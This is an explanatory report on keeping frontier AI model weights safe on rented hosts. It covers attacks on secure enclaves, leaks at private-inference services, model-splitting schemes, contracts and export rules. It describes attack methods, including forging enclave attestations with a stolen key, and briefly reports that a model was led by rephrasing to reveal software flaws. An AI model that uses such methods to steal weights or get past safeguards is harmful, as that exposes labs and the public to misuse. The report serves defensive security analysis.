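WireTap read the data travelling to and from memory, as Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* describes. Battering RAM secretly redirected some of the processor's memory requests. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack, reports that it extracted sensitive data from protected servers. TEE.fail matters most for current AI servers because it works on newer memory. The attacker also has to take over the operating system, according to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

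WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. If a processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same. An attacker who watches enough memory traffic can recognise repeated values and use them to work out a secret. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers avoided this but protected at most 512 megabytes. Intel changed the method to support up to a terabyte.

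With TEE.fail, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026, *Poster*) extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with all security updates installed. They could then sign false attestations for any computer. They also presented an attestation from another machine's Nvidia GPU as their own, and ran GPU work unprotected while appearing to use an enclave.

A stolen attestation key is more serious for a lab than losing the data on one machine, because an attacker could use it to make an unprotected computer look like an approved enclave. If the lab's key service accepted any genuine Intel processor, it would send that computer the key that decrypts the weights. The attacker could get the attestation key from a second-hand processor, without entering a building where the lab's model runs.

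Chuang and colleagues report that Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside what their enclaves are meant to stop. Intel told the researchers that a software update can't change the memory encryption in its current processors. SC Media reports that neither company plans a fix. Nvidia likewise excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats its confidential mode covers.

These devices don't work on an H200's or B300's own memory, which sits in the same package as the chip and has no slot to tap. It is unclear whether that memory is encrypted. Chrapek and colleagues say the H100 leaves it unencrypted and Blackwell chips encrypt it, but Yin and Wang say Blackwell only controls access to it. If Yin and Wang are right, someone who could read the memory directly would find the weights in plaintext, but reading it would take much more skill and equipment than TEE.fail.

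### Can guards close the gap?

Data centres have guards, cameras and locked rooms, so few people could insert a device unnoticed. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that machines in tightly guarded places are therefore more resistant to physical attacks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that cloud companies also sell the technology on this basis, with the chip maker blocking software attacks and the cloud company protecting the hardware.

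The argument holds for burglars and dishonest technicians. A thousand dollars of equipment is cheap compared with a frontier model, but getting time alone with a running server may be very difficult. The argument fails when the host itself wants the weights, because the host controls physical access to the servers.

| Site | Who controls access to the hardware | Whom an enclave is likely to stop |
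|---|---|---|
| Large cloud | The host | Remote administrators, other customers, most intruders |
| Neocloud in a leased building | The host and often a separate developer | The same, if both companies guard the site well |
| Customer's premises | The customer | Staff and intruders who can't reach the hardware |
| Farm or home | The farmer or household | Attackers who work only through software |

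Enclaves are thus least reliable at the sites where a lab most wants to avoid trusting the operator. This particularly affects the Weight Custody Manifest, since a customer with the model on its own premises has plenty of time alone with the machine. Pogorelec notes that the manifest's checks can't distinguish a valid attestation key from a stolen one.

Guards at the lab's own sites also don't protect against keys stolen elsewhere. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the key service accept only specific processors known to be in secure buildings. Running 1,000 copies of the example model on 2,000 servers, each with two processors, would require a list of 4,000 processors. The list is easy to keep, but the lab has to rely on the host to say where each processor is, or send its own staff to check.

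Inspections could make tampering harder to hide. Apple takes X-ray and optical scans of the circuit boards in its private AI servers during manufacturing, then scans a sample again after installation. A lab could ask a large host to let an independent inspector do similar checks. Inspecting a thousand small sites might cost more than the enclaves.

### Faults in services that already use enclaves

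In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) reviews several companies that use enclaves to keep prompts private. His November article followed tests with planted secrets that had exposed leaks at some hosts. The failures he describes didn't require breaking the hardware.

At Phala, intruders got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave and reached a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Someone had reported similar problems there before. Users therefore have to check the attestation of the machine that receives their prompts, because other machines at the same company may be properly protected even if that one isn't.

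NEAR AI ran SGLang inside an enclave but did not set a password for SGLang's administrative functions. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used a second flaw, in NEAR AI's own software, to reach one of those functions and run malicious code. Volunteer auditors had noticed the missing password in August but missed the two steps that made the attack possible.

Venice, a company that resells private inference, had a weakness in how it encrypted answers. The key that determined who could read an answer was outside the encrypted part of the request, so an insider at Venice could have replaced it with their own. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed this. He found only one professional audit of the software that these services share, and no programme that pays people to report flaws in them.

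These services mostly run open models, so the intruders had no secret weights to steal. A lab would probably test its software more thoroughly, but its serving stack is also larger and changes often. If the NEAR AI attack succeeded against an enclave holding the example model, the intruder's code would run beside the plaintext weights. The attestation would still look normal, because the hardware measured the program before the attack. The lab would then depend on its egress limit to slow the theft.

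## Splitting or disguising the model

An enclave still puts all the weights on the host's machine and relies on the hardware to protect them. Several research groups have looked for ways to keep the host from ever having a usable copy, by disguising the model or withholding part of it.

### Dividing the layers between hosts

The simplest method gives each host a run of consecutive layers. If four hosts shared the example model's 61 layers, each would hold about 250 gigabytes of weights. One host's layers can't produce an answer by themselves, but splitting the model this way delays every token.

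The protection disappears if the hosts cooperate, because they can copy and combine their parts of the model. A thief who can exploit a software flaw shared by all four hosts can do the same without their help.

In open networks such as Petals, one participant can collect the parts over time. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, consider an attacker who keeps leaving and rejoining under new names:

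chance of holding every part at some point ≈ (p × R × T)^S

Here p is the attacker's share of the machines, R is the number of copies of the model, T is the number of times the network reassigns machines, and S is the number of parts. If ten copies are running, an attacker with 1% of the machines can expect to have most or all of the parts after about ten reassignments.

A host may also be able to replace the parts it lacks. If it can send inputs to the missing layers and see the outputs, it can train new layers to imitate them. For a single matrix, it doesn't need training. It can calculate a matrix with 4,096 columns exactly from 4,096 independent inputs and their outputs.

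Long and colleagues propose changing the parts so that pieces taken at different times don't fit together. Suppose one host multiplies its results X by a matrix V, and the next host multiplies what it receives by U. The hosts choose a random matrix T, fold it into V and fold its inverse into U:

(X × V × T) × (T⁻¹ × U) = X × V × U

The answer stays the same. The hosts then discard T and repeat the process with a new T, so a copy of the first host's weights from noon does not match a copy of the second host's weights from one o'clock.

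In a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama, changing the weights every 30 seconds increased the delay by about 3% and GPU memory use by 10%. An attacker who joined mismatched layers had to retrain them with at least 60% of the computing needed to train the model from scratch. This falls short of the standard in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), which requires extraction to cost more than training.

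This method would help against a thief who breaks into one host after another, but not if the hosts all copy their parts at the same moment. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest, and they ran their tests on a single machine.

### SLIP: keeping the most valuable part

*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) splits individual matrices between a trusted machine and a cheap, untrusted host. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from largest to smallest. The trusted machine keeps the largest patterns, which make up a small but valuable part of the matrix, and the host gets the rest.

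A matrix with two rows and two columns shows the idea (a semicolon separates the rows):

[6 4; 4 6] = [5 5; 5 5] + [1 −1; −1 1]

The trusted machine keeps the first part and the host gets the second. If the input is (1, 2), the full matrix gives (14, 16). The two machines can reach that answer without showing the host the input:

1. In advance, the trusted machine picks a random mask, say (7, 3), and multiplies it by the host's part, which gives (4, −4).
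2. It adds the mask to the input and sends the host (8, 5).
3. The host multiplies this by its part and returns (3, −3).
4. The trusted machine subtracts (4, −4), which leaves (−1, 1). It adds (15, 15), the result from its own part, and gets (14, 16).

The real system works with whole numbers that wrap around at a large limit, like the hours on a clock, so a fresh random mask makes every masked value equally likely, whatever the input was.

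This matrix is too small to be safe. The patterns are always at right angles to each other, so the host can work out the direction of the hidden one and has only its size left to find. Refael and colleagues therefore require the trusted machine to keep at least two patterns, and in practice use about 50 for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. Storing those 50 takes only 2.4% as many numbers as storing the full matrix.

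#### What the proofs cover

*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) proves that the host learns nothing from the exchange beyond the model's input, its output and the part of the model the host already has. The proof shows that someone without the secret part could imitate the trusted machine's messages with random numbers, and the host couldn't tell the difference. This holds however much computing power the host has.

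They also cover a host that returns false results. The trusted machine checks each reply against a random combination it computed in advance. With 70 layers, one check per layer and numbers that wrap around at about two billion, a false result would go undetected at most once in 30 million attempts.

Both proofs assume a "safe" split, in which the host's part is no more help in copying the model than ordinary queries would be. Nobody has proved that such a split exists for a real language model. The proofs also concern simple layered networks in which the trusted machine masks the input to every layer after the first. They don't directly cover the version that Refael and colleagues describe for practical use, in which only some layers are split and the trusted machine sends unmasked results to the host whenever the next layer isn't split.

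Neither version hides the user's prompt or the answer from the host, which can still collect them for distillation.

#### Whether the host's part is worthless

Refael and colleagues tested the split on three models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. In some types of layer, removing fewer than ten patterns from a single block raised perplexity from about 10 to thousands.

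They then tried to repair the host's part of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, by training it on a public dataset. The repair failed when the host had 92% to 97.5% of the model, but it became easier as they gave the host more. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because they adjusted only a small set of added weights for ten passes through one dataset, and a thief who wanted a frontier model could spend far more on the repair.

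The masks cancel exactly, so SLIP itself does not reduce accuracy. However, converting a model to whole numbers can reduce it, as Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpliTEE* about an older masking system.

#### Traffic and delay

Refael and colleagues calculated the delay rather than measuring it. They simplified Llama 2 to 224 plain layers and split 70 of them, with the trusted machine in a cloud and the host's part on a small device. For a 32-token input, they estimated 222 milliseconds in total, with only 1.5% of the arithmetic on the trusted machine.

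The true delay would be much longer. Their calculation adds the 35-millisecond network delay once, but each of the 70 split layers needs its own exchange. The network delay alone would therefore be about 2.5 seconds per output token. Their formula for traffic also gives 18.5 million numbers, ten times the figure in their results. At 4 bytes each, sending these numbers over the assumed 25-megabyte-per-second connection would add another three seconds to the first token.

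The trusted machine would therefore have to be in the host's building, perhaps as an enclave. Even there, each token requires about 2.3 megabytes of traffic. At the example model's rate of 20,000 tokens per second, that would be 46 gigabytes per second.

#### The cost of fresh masks

The trusted machine has to multiply each mask by the host's large part of the matrix, which is the work the host was meant to do. It can do this multiplication in advance but can't avoid it. In the Llama 2 calculation, fresh masks would raise the trusted machine's share of the arithmetic from 1.5% to about a third.

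The delay estimate is for a system that avoids this overhead by mixing each mask from 50 stored ones. Each stored mask is a fixed list of 4,096 numbers, so the mixtures can vary in only 50 independent ways. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) shows that a host that works out those ways can filter out the noise and see most of what the mask was meant to hide.

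Saini and colleagues used this weakness against a design like TransLinkGuard, which shuffles a model's weights and keeps the secret order in an enclave. In simulations, they recovered the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in about 6 minutes, and of a 405-billion-parameter model in 101 minutes. They list SLIP among systems with the same pattern of masking and restoring, but didn't attack it.

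They also measured the safe alternative, which computes fresh masks as needed in a processor's enclave. The 8-billion-parameter model then took 187 seconds to produce its first token, compared with 3.6 seconds with stored masks. SLIP's security proof requires fresh masks, but its speed estimate uses stored ones, so no published result shows that it can be both safe and fast.

### CloakLM: scattering the weights in memory

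CloakLM, by Jain and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, leaves all the weights on the host's accelerators but makes them hard to find. It is meant to stop three kinds of attacker:

- Another customer's machine, or one that isn't running the model, reads the accelerator's memory over the network or through altered driver software.
- Another customer's GPU reads it through the fast links between chips.
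- Someone in the building attaches a device to the connection between the processor and the GPU.

All three get raw data without the map of which weights are where. Normally they don't need the map, because serving software stores each matrix in one long stretch and loads the layers in order. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their contents in 2-megabyte pieces. It can move the pieces again while the model runs, and it fills the connection to the processor with meaningless traffic to slow copying.

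Jain and colleagues tested two known attacks. In the first, they rebuilt 11 gigabytes of a Llama model from an ordinary memory copy in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. They simulated the second attack, which monitors the connection, on a small model that sorts items into two classes. Shuffling the addresses cut the stolen model's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, no better than chance.

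In tests on models of up to 30 billion parameters, answering did not slow measurably. The meaningless traffic added 9 seconds to the loading time of an 8-billion-parameter model and 36 seconds to that of the largest. Each reshuffle takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU. If the example model stopped to reshuffle every 1,500 steps, or about every 39 seconds, it would lose roughly 4% of its output.

An attacker who also controls the operating system, the software that runs virtual machines or the GPU's firmware can read the map and put the pieces back in order. Jain and colleagues treat such attackers as out of scope and describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". A host that rents out virtual machines has this control, so CloakLM protects a lab from the host's other customers and from some intruders, but not from the host. A thief with enough time might also match pieces by patterns in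 the weights, which the tests didn't cover.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Only someone with the key can read the result. In principle, a lab could encrypt its weights this way and let any host run the model.

Current systems mostly encrypt the user's input and leave the weights readable, and even this works only on a small scale. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*, ran all 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100, with an input of 128 tokens. *Cerium* (2025) used the same model and input length on up to eight GPUs. It was evaluated on multiple-choice questions because the system couldn't handle enough tokens for standard tests. The median coding-agent request in AgentX is about 1,100 times as long as the 128-token inputs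 used in both papers.

Encrypted numbers also take far more memory. With the settings in *Cachemir* (2026), which adds a KV cache to encrypted inference, a block of 32,768 encrypted numbers takes about 29 megabytes, or 880 bytes per number. If the lab encrypted the example model's trillion weights in the same format, they would fill the memory of more than 6,000 H200s instead of 16.

Engineers are still making these systems faster. *TurboFHE* (2026), for example, automatically plans how to divide the encrypted work among GPUs. But making them a few times faster would not be enough for a trillion-parameter model.

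Program obfuscation, which would let a host run a program without being able to understand it, is even less practical. *SLIP-SEC* cites an estimate that one simple logical operation on 32 bits would take 77 seconds to run and 11.6 gigabytes to store.

### Hiding prompts is a different problem

Several recent systems look similar but mainly protect the user's prompt from the company that runs the model. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Talaria. The cloud's GPUs hold the weights in plaintext, and an enclave that the user controls masks the data before sending it to the GPUs. This cut the share of tokens that an attacker could reconstruct from over 97.5% to 1.34%. Talaria also hides the weights, but only from the user.

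SpliTEE likewise leaves the weights with the provider. It adds random noise to the data that leaves the enclave and removes the noise's effect afterwards. On models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, it was nearly twice as fast as running everything in a processor's enclave.

Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026), in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, divide a user's query between two servers that must not cooperate. Their method works for a model with 70 billion parameters and adds no work for the servers, but the model's weights must already be public.

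### The methods compared

None of the methods that withhold weights from the host has been shown to work on a model near the example's size. CloakLM is the easiest to add to an existing service, and a lab could use it together with enclaves.

| Method | What the host learns | Slowdown | Largest model tested | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers divided between hosts | Its own layers and the results that pass through them | Network delay on every token | 176 billion parameters | None if hosts cooperate |
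| Divided layers that keep changing | The same, but copies from different times don't fit together | About 3%, plus the network delay | 1 billion in answering; about 1.5 billion in training | Empirical |
| SLIP | Most of the weights, and all prompts and answers | 0.22 seconds estimated; at least 2.5 seconds per token over the Internet | 7 billion | Masking proved for simple networks; safety of the split empirical |
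| CloakLM | Everything, if it controls the software | None measurable in answering; slower loading | 30 billion | Empirical |
| Encrypted input | The weights, but not the prompt | Very large; about 880 bytes per encrypted number | 8 billion | Proved, under standard assumptions in cryptography |

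## Security standards, contracts and export rules

Where technology can't keep the weights from a host, a lab depends on the host's contractual promises. Cloud companies usually secure the building, the hardware and the underlying software, and the customer secures everything it runs on top.

Standard cloud terms often limit what a host must pay after a failure to about a year's fees. Labs negotiate their own contracts and seldom publish the security terms. Suppose a host runs 100 of the lab's 1,000 copies of the example model and earns $42 million a year in fees. If a theft cost the lab $1 billion, a limit of one year's fees would cover about 4% of the loss. Compensation therefore can't replace good security, and the contract is useful mainly for requiring the host to take security measures before anything goes wrong.

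Hurel and colleagues show how a contract could divide the work more precisely. They list safeguards for outside evaluations of a lab's closed model, classify each as technical, procedural or contractual, and assign it to the lab, the evaluator or both. Their study, which had Google's support and drew on 39 experts, doesn't cover hosts. A similar list for a host could name the staff who may touch the machines, require the lab's consent before the host uses another company's building, and set a deadline for reporting a break-in.

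### What the labs' own policies cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 and was still current in early December. In it, the company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, a set of safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company first applied them to a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025.

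The protections exclude state attackers and some insiders. On 14 May 2025, the same month it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic widened the exclusion for insiders. The earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new one excluded "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders".

It is unclear whether the 2025 standard covers a host's staff. An engineer who maintains the software beneath a lab's virtual machines may have as much access as a sophisticated insider but works for another company. The standard covers the threat if Anthropic counts that engineer as a corporate spy, but not if it counts the engineer as an insider.

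The table of security recommendations in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy mentions employees, contractors, users and states, but not hosts. The policy also requires a designated officer to review "major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships)" for consistency with it. Anthropic could use this review to examine a host's security before signing, but the clause sets no minimum standard.

Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. If AI dramatically speeds up AI research, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the level meant to stop most standard operations by leading state hackers, but it does not commit to meeting that level alone. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had reached the threshold for AI speeding up AI research, based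 on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress.

Anthropic therefore now recommends a level of security for the industry that it has not promised to reach itself. Its own plans at this threshold include ambitious security research projects and complete logs of critical AI development work. On rented machines, Anthropic couldn't reach SL4 without its hosts' help.

Part of the recommendation would make it easier for labs to run models on competitors' hardware. Anthropic suggests that companies under a credible, industry-wide safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. If Google, Amazon and SpaceX all joined such a regime, a lab could concentrate on attackers outside it, but these hosts would still have a commercial reason to want a rival's model.

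Many of the security controls Anthropic described in October 2024 work only in software that Anthropic runs. It planned to review changes to its infrastructure, audit its cloud accounts for mistakes and plant fake weights to catch intruders. An administrator at the hosting company could avoid all of these by reading a machine's memory from a layer below Anthropic's software.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) requires a "High" standard of security for models that reach its "High" level of dangerous capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) recommends security at about RAND's SL2 for a model that gives serious help with chemical or biological weapons, and about SL4 for one that could automate AI research.

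All three policies cover a lab's own conduct, and a host has to follow them only if its contract includes them. Google also hosts Anthropic's models, but its policy for its own weights doesn't oblige it to treat Anthropic's weights the same way.

### Who can open what in a managed service

In each region, Amazon Bedrock keeps each lab's model in a separate account that the lab cannot access. Microsoft similarly hosts OpenAI's models in its own Azure environment, separate from the services OpenAI runs. Google offers other labs' models, including Claude, as a managed service on its cloud.

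Smaller hosts make similar promises. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, says it never sends customers' data back to a model's creator. This is easy for an open model such as DeepSeek's, because the creator plays no part in running it. With OpenAI's models, DigitalOcean's customers also depend on OpenAI's rules for keeping data.

Separate accounts protect customers' prompts from the lab much better than they protect the weights from the host, because the host controls the permissions. The table shows which promises technology can enforce.

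| Promise | What enforces it | Can the lab check? |
|---|---|---|
| The lab can't read customers' prompts | Account permissions, which the host can change | Yes, by trying to get in |
| The host's staff don't copy the weights | The host's own permissions and logs | Only if the contract allows audits |
| The weights stay at agreed sites | The contract | Only by inspection |
| The host destroys its copies when the contract ends | The contract | No, since someone may have kept a copy |
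| Only approved software receives the key | An enclave, if the service uses one | Yes, through attestation, unless someone has stolen a signing key |

The weights could also be stolen even if the host keeps its promise about what staff can access, because an intruder who takes over the system that controls access may be able to grant themselves permission.

### Two million prompts with fake secrets

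In November 2026, outsiders obtained rare evidence of how well hosts keep promises about users' prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes tests by Dragos, an industrial security company, that found break-ins at three hosts and also found services that ignored privacy settings. The tests examined users' data but not weights.

From July to November, Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Constantin (2026) explains in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that each prompt contained unique web links and working login credentials, including keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use those keys, so any use meant that someone had read a prompt, and Dragos could tell which one.

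None of the three hosts knew about the break-ins until Dragos told them. The earliest dated from mid-July. In the largest, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, along with the roughly 200 keys those requests contained. They tested some of the keys within hours, looked for more credentials and tried to add users of their own. Dragos thinks they almost certainly copied real customers' requests too.

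Some of the stolen requests had a "zero data retention" setting, which means the host doesn't routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. This setting can reduce how much an intruder finds in storage, but it doesn't stop someone from copying requests as they arrive.

Other leaks happened without a break-in. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), some requests went through a market where the cheapest seller gets the job, and sellers could turn on logging and read customers' prompts. The sellers Dragos traced seemed to be individuals on home connections, and they tried to log in to test servers that the researchers had set up.

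Dragos also found that the systems of a Chinese lab, which it didn't name, had extracted links from more than half of the prompts sent to the lab's models, and from about two thirds of the requests marked for no data collection or zero retention. MiniMax, a Chinese lab, separately acknowledged that its security system had saved links from some forwarded requests, including requests marked for zero retention, and had opened some of the links automatically. It turned the system off for the routes it had confirmed and deleted the saved links. MiniMax found no sign that other parts of the prompts had reached third parties.

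OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many hosts, responded on 22 November. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it dropped three hosts and removed 125 endpoints from its zero-retention list. An endpoint is one host's service for one model. Some were removed only as a precaution, so not all 125 had necessarily leaked data. OpenRouter found no break-in at the company itself and is adapting Dragos's method for regular tests.

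Together AI was one of the hosts that reported a leak. Its *Security event* (2026) covers prompts from June and July. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that the company had stored samples from three models in a private repository for testing. An AI coding agent then accidentally published a password to that repository. An intruder downloaded the samples, which included five of the planted credentials.

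A contract doesn't always stop a host from keeping a customer's data. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, notes that the software company Notion found that a host, Fireworks AI, had kept Notion's data despite a zero-retention contract. Kang argues that users need evidence of what the software does, as well as a promise.

His group is trying to provide this evidence with mathematical proofs. One of its systems proves that a small program for running Llama 2 can't create or change files, and can send output only through one private channel. A similar proof could show that a frontier lab's attested program doesn't leak data, but that program is far larger, runs on many chips and changes often.

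#### What the tests suggest about weights

Prompts are easier to steal than weights. A host may copy prompts into logs, monitoring tools and test samples, and a useful password takes up only a few bytes. The password that Together AI leaked opened a store of prompts, so it would not have given access to a model's weights. Many hosts on OpenRouter also run open models, whose weights they have no reason to hide.

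The slow detection is more worrying. If an attacker had stayed inside a host's inference servers from mid-July to mid-November, they could have copied out the one-terabyte example model despite an egress limit of one megabit per second, since that would take 93 days. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) also describes how the attacker in its November break-in moved from one server to other systems and downloaded account details for about 100 users.

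The tests can't show what share of hosts would lose weights. Dragos could detect only people who used its bait, so it would have missed a thief who copied prompts and left the keys alone. The results also come mostly from services open to any customer, and a lab can demand much more from a host that earns billions of dollars from it.

A lab could still run similar tests on its own hosts. It might plant fake weights beside the real ones, as Anthropic planned to do on its own systems, and see whether anyone opens them. It could also place unique passwords in a host's maintenance notes or in the lab's settings. None of these tests would detect a thief who took only the real weights.

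OpenRouter checks where requests go to find hosts that secretly forward them to another company. Similar checks would be useful for weights, because a large cloud can rent machines from a neocloud. A lab should know who runs each building before it sends a copy of its weights there.

### Rules for sending weights abroad

The United States came close to controlling exports of weights directly. In January 2025, the Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule on advanced chips and model weights. It would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with broad exceptions for companies from the United States and 18 close allies. The rule exempted open weights and the weights of closed models weaker than the best open model.

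A common estimate of the operations used in training is

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training the example model, with 32 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, would have taken about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirty-fifth of the threshold. A lab could have sent it abroad without a licence, even though its weights might be worth a great deal. The largest models of late 2026 would probably be above the threshold, so a lab would probably have needed a licence to run them with a local host in India or the Gulf.

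On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply with the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw it and not enforce it. Exporters still needed licences for advanced chips, and older restrictions on helping foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence still applied. There was no longer a separate licence requirement for sending closed weights to an ordinary commercial data centre abroad.

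#### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The government can still act against a particular company. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then took both models offline and released a later model, Mythos 5.2, in November.

As Roytburg describes it, the order covered who could use the models but not where their weights could be stored. It still matters to a lab that rents machines, because the lab may owe its hosts the minimum rent even while it can't sell the model. If a future order covered weights, a host would have to check the nationality of every engineer who could read them, even at a site in the United States, because American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export.

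Media reports traced the June order to Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its largest hosts. Amazon's researchers reportedly got Fable to give information about software flaws by rephrasing a question, and the company took the result to the White House. Some reports say Amazon told Anthropic first. Anthropic called the flaws minor and said competing models could find the same ones.

Amazon may have been acting out of real concern. But David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Roytburg that Amazon would often see Anthropic as an enemy because Amazon also sells competing models. Better protection of the weights would have made no difference, since Amazon's researchers needed only to use the released model.

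Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the disputed ability a normal feature of models that write secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, complained that "there's nothing open and public about how we are determining this". Labs and hosts can't easily plan for an order made this way. Under the January 2025 rule, which had many critics, a lab could at least calculate whether its model was covered.

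#### American chips in the Gulf

In the Gulf, the United States controls data centres mainly through licences for chips. In May 2025, it agreed with the United Arab Emirates on a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where American companies would operate much of the computing. The Emirates promised to align their security rules with American ones to stop chips from being diverted.

In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, of up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s each. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. At eight chips per copy, 35,000 GB300s could hold more than 4,000 copies of the example model.

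These conditions protect weights only indirectly. Guards, staff checks and reports on who uses the machines make theft harder, but someone can still copy the weights without removing any chips. A lab that runs a frontier model there needs its own terms on keys, enclaves and outgoing data. It also has to consider the host country's intelligence services, which a contract with a company may not restrain.

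### The EU's duty to secure weights

The EU's AI Act covers weights more directly. Since August 2025, it has required companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to maintain adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The example model would also fall below this threshold, with a little under a third as many operations.

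The duty falls on the company that provides the model, so a lab can't avoid it by renting machines. If a host's poor security exposes the weights, the European Commission can ask why the lab chose that host. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of $17 billion every three months, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion.

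A voluntary code of practice explains how a lab can comply. Its measures include keeping a register of every device and location that stores the weights, encrypting stored copies and limiting physical access to data centres. It also recommends enclaves where feasible. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

A register is easy to keep accurate for three large sites, but much harder for a thousand small ones or for a cloud that moves customers between buildings. Under the code, labs need not apply these security measures to a model weaker than one with public weights. As open models improve, a lab can therefore use less secure hosts for its older models and still comply with the code.

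### Should frontier weights stay at vetted sites?

A government could go further and allow the strongest models only at sites that inspectors have approved. The main argument for this is that the lab doesn't bear all the harm from a theft. It loses sales, but other people may suffer if the thief removes the safeguards and uses the model for attacks. A lab that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security, and competitors' low prices add to the pressure to keep that spending down.

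Anthropic warns in its policy that if careful companies slow down while others don't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It would prefer outside bodies to judge the safety of all leading developers, with similar standards across countries. An approved-site rule would fit that approach and give smaller labs the same protection that the largest can negotiate.

The rule's cost depends on how much it raises rents. The example lab pays about $420 million a year for 16,000 accelerators. If approved sites charged 15% more, the lab would pay an extra $63 million a year. If a theft cost $1 billion, the rule would need to lower the yearly chance of theft by 6.3 percentage points to pay for itself.

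If each site had an independent 1% chance of theft, moving from 30 sites to three would lower the chance of at least one theft by 23 percentage points. Using fewer sites would do little about a flaw they all share, so the rule would help most if inspectors find and fix such flaws.

Delays may cost more than the higher rent. Labs are short of machines, and a new site earns nothing while it waits for approval. If inspections delayed a tenth of the example lab's fleet by six months, the lab would have to serve users with 100 fewer copies of the model for that time or buy expensive short-term capacity.

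Other countries have reasons to object. A government that uses AI in hospitals or public offices may want the model on its own soil, where a foreign government can't easily have it switched off. Linthicum warned after the June order that foreign customers might turn to models from their own countries, though he thought Europe had no real alternative. A strict American rule that pushed customers towards open Chinese models would protect American weights but do little to limit the spread of AI.

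The rule would also favour the largest clouds, which can afford guards, inspections and special hardware. A neocloud with little money may fail or not apply. Labs would then depend even more on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with them. An inspector could check whether these companies protect a lab from intruders, but it would be harder to show that the companies don't misuse their own access.

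A narrower rule would reduce most of these costs. It could cover a model only while stealing it would give attackers abilities they can't get from open-weight models. The January 2025 rule had an exemption of this kind. Labs could then run older models on cheaper, more scattered hosts and keep the newest at a few well-defended sites. But regulators would have to compare models often, and labs would have an incentive to understate how capable their newest models were.
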